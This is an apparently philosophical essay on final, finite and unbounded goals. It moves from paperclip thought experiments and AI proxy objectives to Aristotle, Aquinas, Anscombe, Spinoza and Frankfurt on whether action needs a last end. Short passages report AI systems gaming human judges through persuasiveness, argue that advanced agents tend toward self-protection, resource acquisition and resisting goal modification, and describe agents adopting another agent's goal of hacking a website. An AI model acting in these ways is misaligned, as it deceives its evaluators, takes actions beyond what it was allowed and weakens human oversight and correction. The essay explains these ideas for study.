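# Finite and Unbounded Final Goals, and the Proxies That Stand in for Them

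## What makes a goal final, finite or unbounded

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves some other goal. For someone saving for a holiday, saving is an instrumental goal, while the holiday, or perhaps the pleasure of it, is closer to a final one. Philosophers since Aristotle have argued about what can be a final goal, and some have asked whether a limited good could ever be one for a being with unlimited desires. Much later, and for practical reasons, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers asked a related question, whether giving a very capable agent a limited goal also limits what the agent does. The answer depends a good deal on what "limited" means, and people use the word for several things without distinguishing them.

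The philosopher David Hume gave an everyday example of a chain of reasons in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his book on the principles of morals. If asked why he exercises, a man says he wants to keep his health. If asked why he wants health, he says sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason, so Hume counted avoiding pain as an ultimate end. The man might instead say that he needs his health for his work, works to get money, and wants money because it buys pleasure. Health is instrumental in both chains, but it serves different ends. Hume added that no such chain can go on forever, a substantive claim that needs its own argument.

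Writers on AI usually say "terminal goal" where philosophers say "final goal". In *Terminal Value*, a wiki entry last updated in 2014, JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek give the example of a student who studies only for a professional qualification. Good grades are instrumental, and getting a job is the terminal value. But presumably he wants the job for something too. The editors accept that people call a goal "terminal" only relative to the step below it, and they reserve the strict sense for the top of an artificial system's own hierarchy of goals.

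A final goal also need not be good, or valuable in any deep sense. Philosophers often use "intrinsic value" for the value a thing has in itself or for its own sake, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* does. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen describe a case for separating intrinsic value, which a thing has because of its internal properties, from final value, which it has if it is valuable as an end. A grandmother's ring might have final value because of who wore it, which is not an internal property of the ring. Whether a goal is final depends on the role it plays in the agent's reasons.

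### Three senses of "finite"

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a goal as a state that steers behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve it. For example, someone who intends to run the Boston marathon makes a training plan, eats well and turns up at the starting line. They also point out that computer scientists write goals down in quite different forms. In classical planning, where a program searches for a sequence of steps, a goal is typically a condition that a state of the world either meets or doesn't. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, the goal is to accumulate as much reward as possible. It is much less obvious what it would mean to finish accumulating reward than to finish a marathon.

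A goal can be finite in three senses. It is completable if some state of the world fully achieves it. It is bounded in value if its value to the agent can never exceed some fixed level, however much of the good there is. It is scope-limited if it concerns only a stated period, place or quantity of resources.

Paperclips are the standard example in this literature because of a thought experiment about an AI whose only final goal is to have as many of them as possible. Four paperclip goals are enough to distinguish the three senses.

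| Final goal | Completable? | Bounded value? | Scope-limited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | No | No | No |
| Exactly one million paperclips | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exactly one million paperclips this year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paperclips whose value approaches a ceiling | No | Yes | No |

For the goal of having as many paperclips as possible, suppose each one counts as much as the one before, so that *n* paperclips are worth *n*. The universe may contain a limited amount of reachable matter, which would limit how many paperclips anyone could make. The "no" under "completable" describes the goal as stated, which includes no stopping point.

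The goal of having exactly one million paperclips gives an outcome a value of 1 if there are exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. It has a stopping point, and no outcome can be worth more than 1. But it isn't scope-limited, because it limits only the number of paperclips, not when or where they have to exist or how much steel and electricity may go into them. Adding "this year" would limit its scope, but only in time.

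The goal with a ceiling is the least intuitive. Let *n* paperclips be worth

$$V(n) = 1 - 2^{-n/1{,}000{,}000}$$

One million paperclips are then worth 0.5, two million 0.75, and ten million about 0.999. Each additional paperclip adds some value, but the total never reaches 1, so no state of the world completes the goal. Any number of paperclips is worth less than twice as much as the first million.

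A final goal that can be completed also has bounded value, at least if it is the agent's only final goal, because no state can be worth more to the agent than one that achieves everything it cares about. But a goal with bounded value may be impossible to complete, since its value can approach a ceiling without ever reaching it. Scope is independent of both properties. For example, "as many paperclips as possible this year" is limited in scope, but as stated it has no stopping point and no cap on its value.

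Some goals don't fit the scheme neatly. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes transient goals, which guide an agent toward a specific target, from invariant goals, which are constraints the agent must maintain continuously. Reaching a car park is a transient goal, while staying in lane is an invariant one that a car can satisfy perfectly at every moment without ever finishing. If perfect lane-keeping is worth a fixed amount over the whole drive, its value is bounded, but the goal can be completed only if it has an end point, such as the end of the trip.

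Two confusions are worth heading off here, because both come up often.

An agent's goal can be unbounded even if each further unit of a resource is worth less to it than the one before. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value resources in this way, which is called diminishing marginal utility. Such a system would take 40 dollars for sure over an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. An agent that values money at its square root would make this choice, since the square root of 40 is about 6.3 and half the square root of 100 is 5. But square roots grow without limit, so this agent's value is unbounded.

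Unbounded value also differs from infinite value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to the standard theory of choice, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), distinguishes the two. A single outcome might have infinite value, as Pascal supposed of eternal life with God, or every outcome might have a finite value with no limit on how large those values get. The goal of making as many paperclips as possible is of the second kind, because any given number of paperclips is worth a finite amount.

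### What an unbounded agent lacks a bound on

Agents can lack limits too, and here "unbounded" covers at least capability, lifespan and the reach of the agent's desires.

Every real agent has limited capability. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) draws on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, that people and machines decide with limited information, computation and time. The "bounded agent" in *General agents contain world models* (2025) has a maximum goal depth (roughly, how many sub-goals it can string together) and a failure rate, between 0 and 1, that caps how far it falls short of an optimal agent on goals up to that depth. An agent with no bound would match the optimal one at every depth, but nobody expects such an agent to exist. A more realistic reading of "unbounded" is "no fixed limit", meaning that capability is always finite but nobody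 can name the level at which it stops rising. The time horizon of AI systems is one limit that moves. It is the difficulty of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which a system still succeeds about half the time. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), it rose on a suite of software tasks from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours as of May 2026.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that a software agent could switch bodies or make exact copies of itself, so the survival of any one copy might matter little. He suggested that the continuity of the goal could be a key part of what survival means for such agents. On this view, an agent has no fixed lifespan if its goal may go on directing action indefinitely, through any number of copies.

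The value an agent can obtain may be bounded even if the agent runs forever. Reinforcement learning commonly discounts later rewards. Suppose an agent receives at most 1 unit of reward a day forever, and each day's reward counts for 99% as much as the previous day's. Its total can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 units. If rewards are not discounted, the total can grow without limit. Abel and Ho list approaches that drop the discount and score the agent by its average reward over an endless run, which in this example can never exceed 1 unit a day.

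The reach of an agent's desires is how much of the world and of the future its final goals concern. An agent's reach can be much wider or narrower than its power. A person with ordinary means and eighty years to live can want there never to be another war, while Bostrom considers a superintelligence whose final goals concern only what happens on its home planet. His orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, would make this separation quite general. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a related distinction between an agent's affordances, the actions open to it, and its goal-directedness, its drive to pursue goals. For example, a chess program prefers winning to losing, but its only available actions are chess moves.

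### Choosing under uncertainty

Agents seldom know what their actions will bring about, so a theory of goals needs some way to get from the value of outcomes to the choice of an act. The usual one is expected utility: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability given the act, add up the results, and choose the act with the highest sum. In symbols,

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

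where *U* is the utility (the value) of an outcome *o* and *P* is its probability if the agent does *A*. The distinction between final and instrumental is built into this. Outcomes are what the agent has non-instrumental preferences about, and acts get their worth from the outcomes they may lead to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it has a utility of 5 in any weather, because the walker stays dry but is encumbered. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. The expected utility is therefore 5 for taking the umbrella and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it, so the walker should take it.

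The better choice can change even if the utilities keep their order. If dry and encumbered is worth 4, wet is worth 2, and dry and free is worth 8, then taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The walker should now leave the umbrella, because the gaps between the three outcomes have changed, although their ranking has not. The two paperclip goals also differ in these gaps. More paperclips are always better under both "as many as possible" and "value approaching a ceiling", but how much better depends on the goal. A ceiling on value is therefore a real difference in the goal, even though it never changes which of two certain outcomes is preferable.

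Expected utility also helps to explain why AI researchers think they can predict something about an agent without knowing its final goal. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification, unless someone explicitly counteracts those tendencies. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is the more general claim that some instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the thesis with agents that want to calculate digits of pi, fill the universe with diamond, or keep a reward button pressed, all of which could use factories. The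 thesis doesn't cover every final goal, though, and two of these three examples are goals of getting as much as possible.

### Four layers at which a goal can change

So far we have taken the agent's goal as given. An artificial agent gets its goal through a process with several steps, and the goal can change at each step. A firm might, for example, want a machine to keep its office supplied with paperclips.

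- The designers intend something: enough paperclips in the stockroom for the year.
- They write down an objective, perhaps "maximise the number of paperclips in the stockroom".
- Training needs a signal that a computer can deliver many thousands of times, say a score from a program that estimates the number of paperclips from a camera image.
- The trained system ends up with a learned goal, the one that best explains its behaviour, which might be full-looking shelves.

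The written objective and the training signal are both proxies, meaning measurable or learnable objectives that stand in for the intended goal. Authors divide the process in different ways. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* distinguishes what the designer wants, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. Separating the written objective from the training signal as well is useful for current language models, because developers commonly train a separate reward model to predict human judgements of answers, then use its scores to adjust the main system. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), named for Goodhart's law (roughly, that a measure becomes a worse guide once people aim at it), treats the mismatch between the learned reward model and human preferences as a misspecification that remains even when the method works as planned.

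The gap between intention and written objective is familiar from ordinary life. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) mention a student who gets marks for correct homework and copies someone else's answers, meeting the stated requirement but learning nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar experimental result, in which AI systems that learned from people's feedback became more persuasive to the people judging them without getting more answers right. The report calls this goal misspecification.

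Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The training had not distinguished "get the coin" from "go to that spot", so rewarding the agent for getting the coin could have produced either goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that a trained system need not maximise the criterion used to train it, and that an observed failure may come from the specification, the learning, poor execution, or a mixture of these. For example, a paperclip machine that drops half its paperclips may have learned the right goal but carry it out poorly.

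"Learned goal" is the least well established of the four notions. *Math for AI safety* treats a precise mathematical definition of an AI system's goals as work still to be done. In the meantime, it recommends describing AI agents as if they had goals, because this increasingly helps to predict what they do. It also reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, a goal they got from another AI agent and not from any human. This case is hard to fit into any neat division of goals into layers.

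A goal can be finite at one layer and lose that finiteness at the next. The firm wanted enough paperclips for a year, which is a goal that can be completed and has a time limit. The objective its designers wrote down is still limited to one place, the stockroom, but has no stopping point or time limit. Had they written "one million paperclips this year", the system might still have learned a goal without an upper limit. Even a goal that stays finite through all four layers may not stop an agent from acquiring more and more resources, if Bostrom is right that an agent asked for 32 paperclips could have reason to do so. This leaves open which kinds of finiteness, if any, limit what an agent will do.

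## Why action is said to need a last end

Hume was not the first to claim that a chain of reasons for acting has to stop somewhere. Aristotle argued for it in the fourth century BC, and the theologian Thomas Aquinas made it a starting point of his ethics in the thirteenth century AD. Both thought that a person who wanted nothing for its own sake would want nothing at all, and so would never act. Aquinas also held that each person has just one last end, which is willed for the sake of nothing further, and that the person wills everything else for the sake of it. This is a separate claim, and the case for it is a good deal weaker.

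### Aristotle's final cause

Aristotle distinguished four kinds of cause in his *Physics*. "Cause" is a slightly misleading translation, since Aristotle's causes are closer to explanations in a very broad sense (Pasnau 2020, *Teleology in the Later Middle Ages*). The material cause of a bronze statue is the bronze. Its formal cause is whatever makes it a statue of this kind rather than, say, a bowl. The efficient cause is the sculptor, the source of the change. The final cause is what the statue is for, perhaps to decorate a hallway. If someone asks why a city went to war, "because there had been a raid" gives an efficient cause and "in order to rule" gives a final one.

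Aristotle's main example of a final cause is health, for the sake of which people go for walks. Health is also the final cause of the means used to restore it, such as drugs and surgical instruments. A final cause need not be a last end, because health explains why the surgeon picks up a scalpel even if the patient wants to be healthy for some further reason.

An end isn't just whatever comes last, either. Aristotle thought it absurd of a poet to say that a dead man had reached the end for which he was born, because death comes last in a life but isn't what the life is for. And not every welcome result is an end. Suppose a man goes to the market on an errand and happens to meet someone who owes him money. If he had known the debtor would be there, he would have gone to collect the money, but he didn't know, so getting it was luck.

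Aristotle thought that final causes operate in nature as well as in deliberate action, and he considered a serious objection to this. Rain falls because vapour rises and cools. The corn grows as a result, but the rain doesn't fall in order to make it grow. Perhaps front teeth likewise come up sharp and back teeth broad by necessity, and animals whose parts happen to suit them survive while the others die out. Aristotle replied that teeth regularly grow this way, that chance results are irregular, and that whatever doesn't come about by chance comes about for an end. This leaves out the possibility of a regular process with no aim, which is more or less what the objection described. Aristotle also counted frequent winter rain as too regular to be a coincidence, so by his test it would fall for an end.

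Aristotle saw no need for a mind behind natural purposes. If the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, he wrote, the wood would produce ships by nature. Pasnau describes how medieval writers moved away from this view. Aquinas took the passage to mean that the art could be in the wood only if a shipbuilder put it there, as God does with natural things. The argument for a last end of action requires neither view, only the premise that people act for ends.

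### First in intention, last in execution

In *Man's Ultimate End*, a set of eight short articles in his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas argues that an end is a cause because it comes first in the agent's intention, though it comes last in execution. This is his reply to the opening objection that an end does not seem to be a cause, because causes come first and ends come last. For example, a woman who wants to live by the sea works out that she needs a house there, land for the house, and a loan for the land. She then acts in the opposite order, starting at the bank. Her intention to live by the sea comes before all these steps and explains them, even though living there comes last.

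Aquinas also makes a stronger claim, that the end is the first of all causes. Matter takes on a form only when an agent acts on it, and an agent acts only because it tends toward some end, since otherwise it "would not do this rather than that". He applies this to everything in nature. People direct themselves to their ends, while things without reason are like an arrow, which flies toward a target because an archer aimed it.

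In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham doubted that reason could establish that natural things act for an end. In his view, the nature of fire is enough to explain why it heats wood rather than cooling it. He thought someone who followed reason alone would ask "for the sake of what?" only about voluntary actions. This seems right, because Aquinas's argument shows that something has to settle which effect an agent produces, but that could be a fixed disposition. The argument works better for deliberate action. A person with a free afternoon and some money could do many things, and we usually explain what he does by citing what he was trying to achieve.

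The claim about human action is also limited to what people do deliberately. Aquinas excludes acts such as stroking one's beard while thinking about something else. He calls these "acts of a man," as opposed to properly "human acts," and he doesn't claim that reason sets an end for them.

### The regress argument

In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle describes the kind of series he wants to rule out, in which someone walks for the sake of health, wants health for the sake of happiness, wants happiness for the sake of something else, and so on forever. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he adds that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, desire would be "empty and vain". Together with Aquinas's version, these passages give roughly the following argument.

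1. Someone who wants one thing only for the sake of another wants the first because he or she wants the second.
2. Suppose a chain of such wants never reached anything that the person wanted for its own sake. Then every want in the chain would depend on a further one, and none would be the source of the others.
3. If each member of a series has its effect only through the member before it, and there is no first member, then nothing in the series has any effect.
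4. So the person would not really have any of the wants in this chain, and would not act on them.
5. But people do have wants, and they act on them.
6. So every chain of wants on which someone acts stops at something that the person wants for its own sake.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Aristotle defends this premise by considering a series with a first, a middle and a last member. The first causes the others, the middle has its effect only because of the first, and the last causes nothing. He says it makes no difference whether there is one middle member or infinitely many. In a series with no first member, every member is a middle one, so there is no cause at all.

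A critic could reply that in an infinite chain each want is explained by the next, so there is nothing left to explain. But this isn't very convincing if the wants are purely derivative. Suppose that everyone in an infinite group has money only by borrowing it from the next person. Each loan has an explanation, but that doesn't explain how there came to be any money. The same reasoning applies to circles of wants, which Aristotle doesn't discuss here. Someone who wanted health only for work, work only for money, and money only for health would have no reason to start pursuing any of them.

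A more modest defence limits the argument to human beings. People have finite minds and finite lives, so nobody can keep an infinite series of purposes in mind or work through one. This version is easier to accept, but unlike the argument from dependence, it wouldn't apply to every possible agent.

Aristotle gives another reason against infinite chains, which is that nobody would try to do anything if he were not going to come to a limit. Aquinas similarly argues that without a last end, no action would reach its term and no intention would come to rest. Whereas the argument from dependence shows that a chain of *reasons* has to stop, this argument from limits, if it works, shows that the *pursuit* has to be able to stop. Only a completable goal could then be a last end.

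The second conclusion is much more doubtful. Suppose a miser wants as much money as possible for its own sake. He wants the next coin because it is more money, and he needs no further reason. Yet no amount of money completes his goal. He can start on the next coin without expecting ever to be finished, because each coin is a limit that he can reach. So the regress argument, at least in its better form, gives no reason to think that a final goal has to be finite.

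Aquinas adds that the order of execution also needs a first step. If every step toward an end required an earlier one, deliberation would go on indefinitely and nobody would begin. The woman who wants to live by the sea has to find something she can do now, such as walking into the bank.

### Which infinite series Aquinas allows

Aquinas ruled out an infinite series of ends only when the ends have an essential order, the term used in the older English translation, *Of Man's Last End*. He had no objection to an infinite series with an accidental order.

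In an essentially ordered series, each member has its effect only because of the one before. A hand moves a stick and the stick moves a stone, and if the hand stops, so does the stone. In an accidentally ordered series, the members follow one another without this dependence. Aquinas's example, elsewhere in the *Summa*, is a craftsman who keeps breaking his hammers and picking up new ones. The tenth hammer comes after the ninth but doesn't depend on it to drive nails. Aristotle similarly notes that the Olympian games come "from" the Isthmian games only in the sense of coming after them.

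Ends can be ordered in either way. Someone who wants medicine for the sake of health would stop wanting it if they stopped caring about health, so these two ends are essentially ordered. Breakfast today and breakfast tomorrow are not essentially ordered, because neither gets its appeal from the other. Aquinas uses more abstract examples, such as that one can always add another unit to a number. One can also will something, will that one wills it, and so on, but this repeats an act of will about the same end without adding a higher one.

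Aquinas's regress argument therefore limits how far back reasons can go, but not how many ends an agent can have one after another. It does not rule out an agent that lives forever and pursues a new end every day, each for its own sake. To show that human life is not like this, Aquinas needs the further claim that people pursue all their other ends for the sake of a single one.

### Whether all the chains end in the same place

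The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that Aristotle reached the further claim by a mistake in logic. Anscombe, in *Intention*, a book first published in 1957, accepts that some chains of reasons must occur if there is such a thing as intentional action at all. But she objects to moving from "every chain stops somewhere" to "there is somewhere that every chain stops". In symbols, with *c* for chains and *e* for ends, the first claim is

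$$\forall c\,\exists e\;(c \text{ stops at } e)$$

and the second is

$$\exists e\,\forall c\;(c \text{ stops at } e)$$

The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Every letter in a postbag has an address, but the letters don't all have to share one. Similarly, one chain of a person's reasons might stop at pleasure and another at the welfare of her children.

It is less clear whether Aristotle made this mistake. John Finnis defends him in *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man*, reading the remark about empty desire as claiming only that each chain of choice has its own point, which might be honour in one case and pleasure in another. The wording of the *Ethics* fits this reading fairly well. Aristotle writes that *if* there is some end for which we desire everything else, and if we don't choose everything for the sake of something else, then this end must be the good.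 The single end is part of the hypothesis. But if Aristotle only supposed that there was a single end, the passage contains no argument for one.

Scott MacDonald took up the same charge on behalf of Aquinas. MacDonald (1991), in *Ultimate Ends in Practical Reasoning*, attributes two objections to Anscombe: that human actions might have no particular end, and that belief in a single end for all of them probably rests on the fallacy. He argues against both, and defends the view that human beings are rational seekers of ultimate ends. The text of the *Summa* gives him a good deal to work with on the second objection. After arguing that a chain of ends can't go on forever, Aquinas asks in a separate article whether one person could have several last ends, and he gives three new arguments that a person couldn't. He would hardly have needed them if he had thought that the regress argument settled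 the matter. (He does write, in a preliminary remark before the regress argument, that one must posit "one last end", so the suspicion isn't baseless.)

The first argument is that a last end is what a person wills as their perfect and complete good, which leaves nothing else to desire. Two things can't both be complete, since each would leave out the other. The second argument is by analogy with reasoning, which starts from what people know naturally. Willing must likewise start from what they desire naturally, and nature tends to only one thing. The third argument is that voluntary actions get their kind from their ends. Everything a person can will belongs to one broad kind, so there must be one last end common to all of it.

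The second and third arguments are weak on their own. The second relies on the premise that nature tends to only one thing, which is close to what Aquinas needs to prove. As for the third, a person's ends might all be of one kind, in that the person sees each as good, without all serving one further end. Similarly, all sports are games, but nobody plays tennis for the sake of games in general.

I think the first argument is valid, but it changes what "last end" means. In the regress argument, a last end is something a person wants for its own sake, while here it is a good that includes everything the person wants. Aquinas's reply to an objection shows the difference. Some philosophers had placed the last end in pleasure, tranquillity, the natural blessings and virtue. Aquinas answers that they took the four together as one complete good. By this standard, someone who values both music and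 friendship for their own sake has a single last end, a life with both in it.

This makes the single end much easier to believe in, but also less informative. Aquinas says that people want everything they want for the sake of their last end, but he allows that they needn't want it as a means to that end. People play games for enjoyment and seek knowledge for its own sake, and both are part of their complete good. They also needn't keep the last end in mind all the time, just as a traveller needn't think about the destination at every step. And although everyone wants a complete good, people disagree about where to find it, some looking to riches and others to pleasure. Aquinas compares this to the way people who all like sweetness may still differ over whether they prefer wine or honey.

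It is still an open question whether people have such an end. Having to choose between ends doesn't show that all of a person's ends are parts of one end. Someone with one free evening who wants both to practise the violin and to visit a friend can choose by preferring one to the other in the circumstances, without a further end that both activities serve. Expected utility theory represents such preferences on a single scale of value, but the scale isn't an additional thing that the person wants.

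The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Practical Reason* reports that medieval philosophers generally agreed that practical reason is in some way directed toward an agent's final end, but disagreed about how. Pasnau describes a problem for the view that this end is the agent's own happiness. Christians are supposed to love God more than themselves, which seems impossible for someone who wills everything for the sake of being happy. The eleventh-century theologian Anselm distinguished two inclinations in the will, one toward advantage and the other toward justice. Aquinas kept a single end by treating creatures as parts of a larger whole. They love God as the good of that whole, just as a hand naturally protects the body at its own expense and a citizen may die for the republic. Pasnau doubts that Aquinas's wider philosophy supports this solution, partly because Aquinas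 himself holds that members of a species don't literally share a common form. Anselm's account at least treats the conflict between happiness and love of God as real.

### Spinoza and the represented end

Even if chains of reasons do stop at ends, it is puzzling how an end could cause anything, since it may not exist yet and may never exist. Pasnau traces the standard medieval answer to the Persian philosopher Avicenna, who held that the end is a cause as a thing in the mind and an effect as a thing in the world. Averroës, writing in Spain in the twelfth century, accepted the distinction but labelled the parts differently. On his account, when someone wants to visit the baths, the thought of the baths is an *efficient* cause, because it gives rise to the desire and the movement. The final cause is the actual bathhouse, because that is where the person wants to go. Pasnau thinks the dispute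 is mostly verbal, and both sides did agree about what happens when someone goes for a bath. But Averroës's version raises the question of what the final cause adds to the explanation.

In the seventeenth century, Baruch Spinoza argued that nature has no aims. Oliver (2013), in *Aquinas and Aristotle's Teleology*, notes that historians commonly describe the rise of modern philosophy partly in terms of the rejection of Aristotelian final causes, with Francis Bacon as an early example. Spinoza's attack on final causes, in the appendix to the first part of his *Ethics*, is probably the most sweeping. He argued that people always act for the sake of something they want, and that they are aware of their desires but ignorant of what causes them. They find eyes useful for seeing, teeth for chewing and the sun for light, and conclude that someone must have made these things for their use. For Spinoza,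 belief in final causes turns nature upside down because it treats effects as causes.

Spinoza also described how defenders of purposes in nature argue. If a stone falls from a roof and kills a man, they ask why the wind was blowing just then and why the man was walking past. They question each answer in turn until they can appeal only to the will of God, which Spinoza called the refuge of ignorance. He thus turned a regress argument against final causes.

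People still act for ends on this view. Spinoza explains these ends with the example of a house in the preface to the fourth part of the *Ethics*. When we say that living in a house was its final cause, we mean only that someone imagined the comforts of living indoors and therefore wanted to build one. That desire is the real cause, an efficient cause like any other. It seems to be a first cause only because people usually don't know what caused it.

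Donald Davidson gave this kind of view its best-known form. As Linne recounts in *Intention and Reasons for Action*, he argued in 1963 that the primary reason for an action is its cause. A primary reason combines a favourable attitude toward some kind of action with a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, a man walks to the shop because he wants to buy milk and believes that he can get it there. His want and belief explain the walk even if the shop has sold out, so the milk itself is not the cause.

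Davidson himself later saw that causing the action isn't enough. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope who wants to be rid of the weight. The climber realises he could do this by loosening his grip, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loosens it. His want and belief caused the movement, which brought about what he wanted, but he didn't do it intentionally. A represented end has to cause an action in the right way, and philosophers have found it difficult to say exactly what that way is.

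If this causal view is broadly correct, the end is not the first of all causes, because the want for it has causes of its own, such as hunger or upbringing, which needn't be further wants. But quite a lot of what Aquinas said about human action is still true. The woman wants a loan because she wants to live by the sea, and she would lose interest in the loan if she stopped wanting to live there. If the bank refused her, she would still want to live there and would look for the money elsewhere. Thompson (1998), in an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe's *Intention*, describes the corresponding order in her work, where repeatedly asking "Why?" about an action leads from means to end, the reverse of the agent's reasoning.

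The end also sets the standard by which the agent corrects mistakes. Anscombe's example is a shopper with a list and a detective who follows him, writing down what he puts in his basket. When his own list doesn't match the basket, the detective changes the list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket. A purely causal account has to explain this difference, because both lists may describe the same groceries equally well.

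The regress argument also still holds, provided it concerns wants and not causes in general. Derivative wants still depend on an underived want. But an agent can have several underived wants, each with its own history, and the causal view gives no reason to think they must all be parts of a single want.

### Why having final ends is useful

On all of these views, means get their value from ends. In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, Harry Frankfurt argues that final ends also get value from the activity they make possible, because without them people would have nothing worthwhile to do. Purposeful activity is part of what makes a life meaningful, and it requires something to aim at. So a final end, which a person values for its own sake, is also useful because it makes possible activity that the person values for its own sake.

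Suppose a retired man is restoring an old boat. He sands the hull so that the boat will sail, and that end gives the sanding its point. But the end also gives him months of absorbing work, which he might miss if someone handed him the finished boat tomorrow. The work is valuable to him both for what it produces and as a way to spend his time.

Frankfurt's reason for thinking that people need final ends differs from Aristotle's. Aristotle thought that someone without a final end could have no real desires. Frankfurt is concerned with what such a life would be like for the person living it, who might still have passing urges but would find little to care about in his activities. Hannah Arendt had made a related remark about people who judge everything by its usefulness, writing that "utility established as meaning generates meaninglessness". Sylvan opens *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*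 with the passage.

If ends matter partly because of the activity they make possible, as Frankfurt argues, then people also have some reason to prefer ends that call for rich and varied work over ends they could achieve with little effort. But they can act on this reason only so far, because they still have to want the end itself. If the man stopped caring whether the boat would ever sail and went on sanding only to keep busy, the sanding would lose much of the point that made it worth doing.

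After the man finishes his boat, he can begin another or take up the violin. Aquinas allowed a series of this kind, in which each end has its own appeal and none depends on the next, to go on forever. A person could therefore have worthwhile things to do for an unlimited time and finish every one of them. So although completing an end stops the activity, it doesn't follow that an end nobody can complete is the best kind to have.

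## Whether a finite good can satisfy an unlimited desire

Aquinas held that a person's last end must leave them nothing else to desire. If people can always think of something more to want, it is hard to see how a limited good could do that, and he concluded that only God does. Aristotle's standard was similar, but he looked for the highest good in an ordinary human life, which is limited in length and in almost every other way.

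### What Aristotle required of the highest good

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, requires the highest good to be complete and self-sufficient. (W. D. Ross translated the Greek for "complete" as "final", while *Happiness as the Goal of Human Life* uses "complete".) An end's completeness depends on why people want it. They want wealth and flutes only for the sake of something else. They want honour, pleasure and virtue partly for their own sake, since they would choose them even if nothing came of them, and partly because they expect to be happier with them. Nobody wants happiness for the sake of honour or anything else, so Aristotle counts it as the most complete end.

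Aristotle calls a good self-sufficient if it makes a life desirable and lacking in nothing by itself. The life he means is shared with parents, children, a wife, friends and fellow citizens. He limits the list to them because extending it to ancestors, descendants and friends' friends would go on forever. He adds that happiness isn't one good among others, because if it were, adding even the smallest of the others would produce something more desirable.

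The highest good can be finite and still fit that remark. Any finite quantity gets bigger when something is added, but a thing can lack nothing without being infinitely large. A 500-piece jigsaw puzzle is complete once every piece is in place, and a 1,000-piece puzzle would be no more complete. Aristotle similarly settles whose lives are relevant before asking whether anything is missing. He also says that being eternal wouldn't make a good any better, just as a white thing that lasts a long time is no whiter than one that lasts a day. Duration does matter to him up to a point, because he says that one swallow doesn't make a summer and that happiness takes a complete life.

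Even so, perhaps no actual life meets the requirement of self-sufficiency. John Finnis, in *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man*, follows an interpretation on which "happiness" in this part of the *Ethics* just means a fully satisfactory life, whatever that contains. On this reading, Aristotle has said what the highest good would have to be like, but he hasn't yet shown that anyone could have it.

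### Wealth with and without a limit

Aristotle gives a more concrete account of limits in his discussion of wealth in the first book of the *Politics*. He regards the food, clothing and tools that a household needs as instruments for living well, and no craft needs unlimited instruments. A carpenter needs saws, for example, but after a certain number another saw is only in the way. So a limited amount of property is enough for a good life, although Aristotle quotes a poem by Solon that denies it.

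Making money through trade has no such limit. Aristotle explains the difference by saying that people who practice an art pursue its end as far as they can, but the end limits how much of the means they use. A doctor wants her patient to be as healthy as possible, so she doesn't prescribe as much medicine as possible. Someone who wants money to run a household likewise has a reason to stop acquiring it, but someone who wants money as an end does not, and may end up like Midas, surrounded by gold with nothing to eat.

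The two people handle the same coins, so a person can easily slip from one attitude into the other. Aristotle thinks people do this because they care about living and not about living well. Their desires have no limit, so they want unlimited means of satisfying them.

His principle is useful, but it doesn't show that every end is unlimited. The doctor wants as much health as possible for her patient, but the patient might reach a point where nothing is left to cure. Money has no such point, so a miser can always want one more coin. An agent like the doctor may therefore pursue an end "without limit", in the sense of never settling for less than all of it, even though the amount to be had is finite.

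### Aquinas on created goods

In *The Things That Man's Beatitude Lies In*, which follows the *Summa*'s articles on the last end, Aquinas considers what beatitude, or perfect happiness, consists in. He rejects riches, honour, fame, power, bodily goods and pleasure before making his general argument against created goods. One of his objections to riches and power is that someone who has them may still lack wisdom or health, so they aren't self-sufficient in Aristotle's sense.

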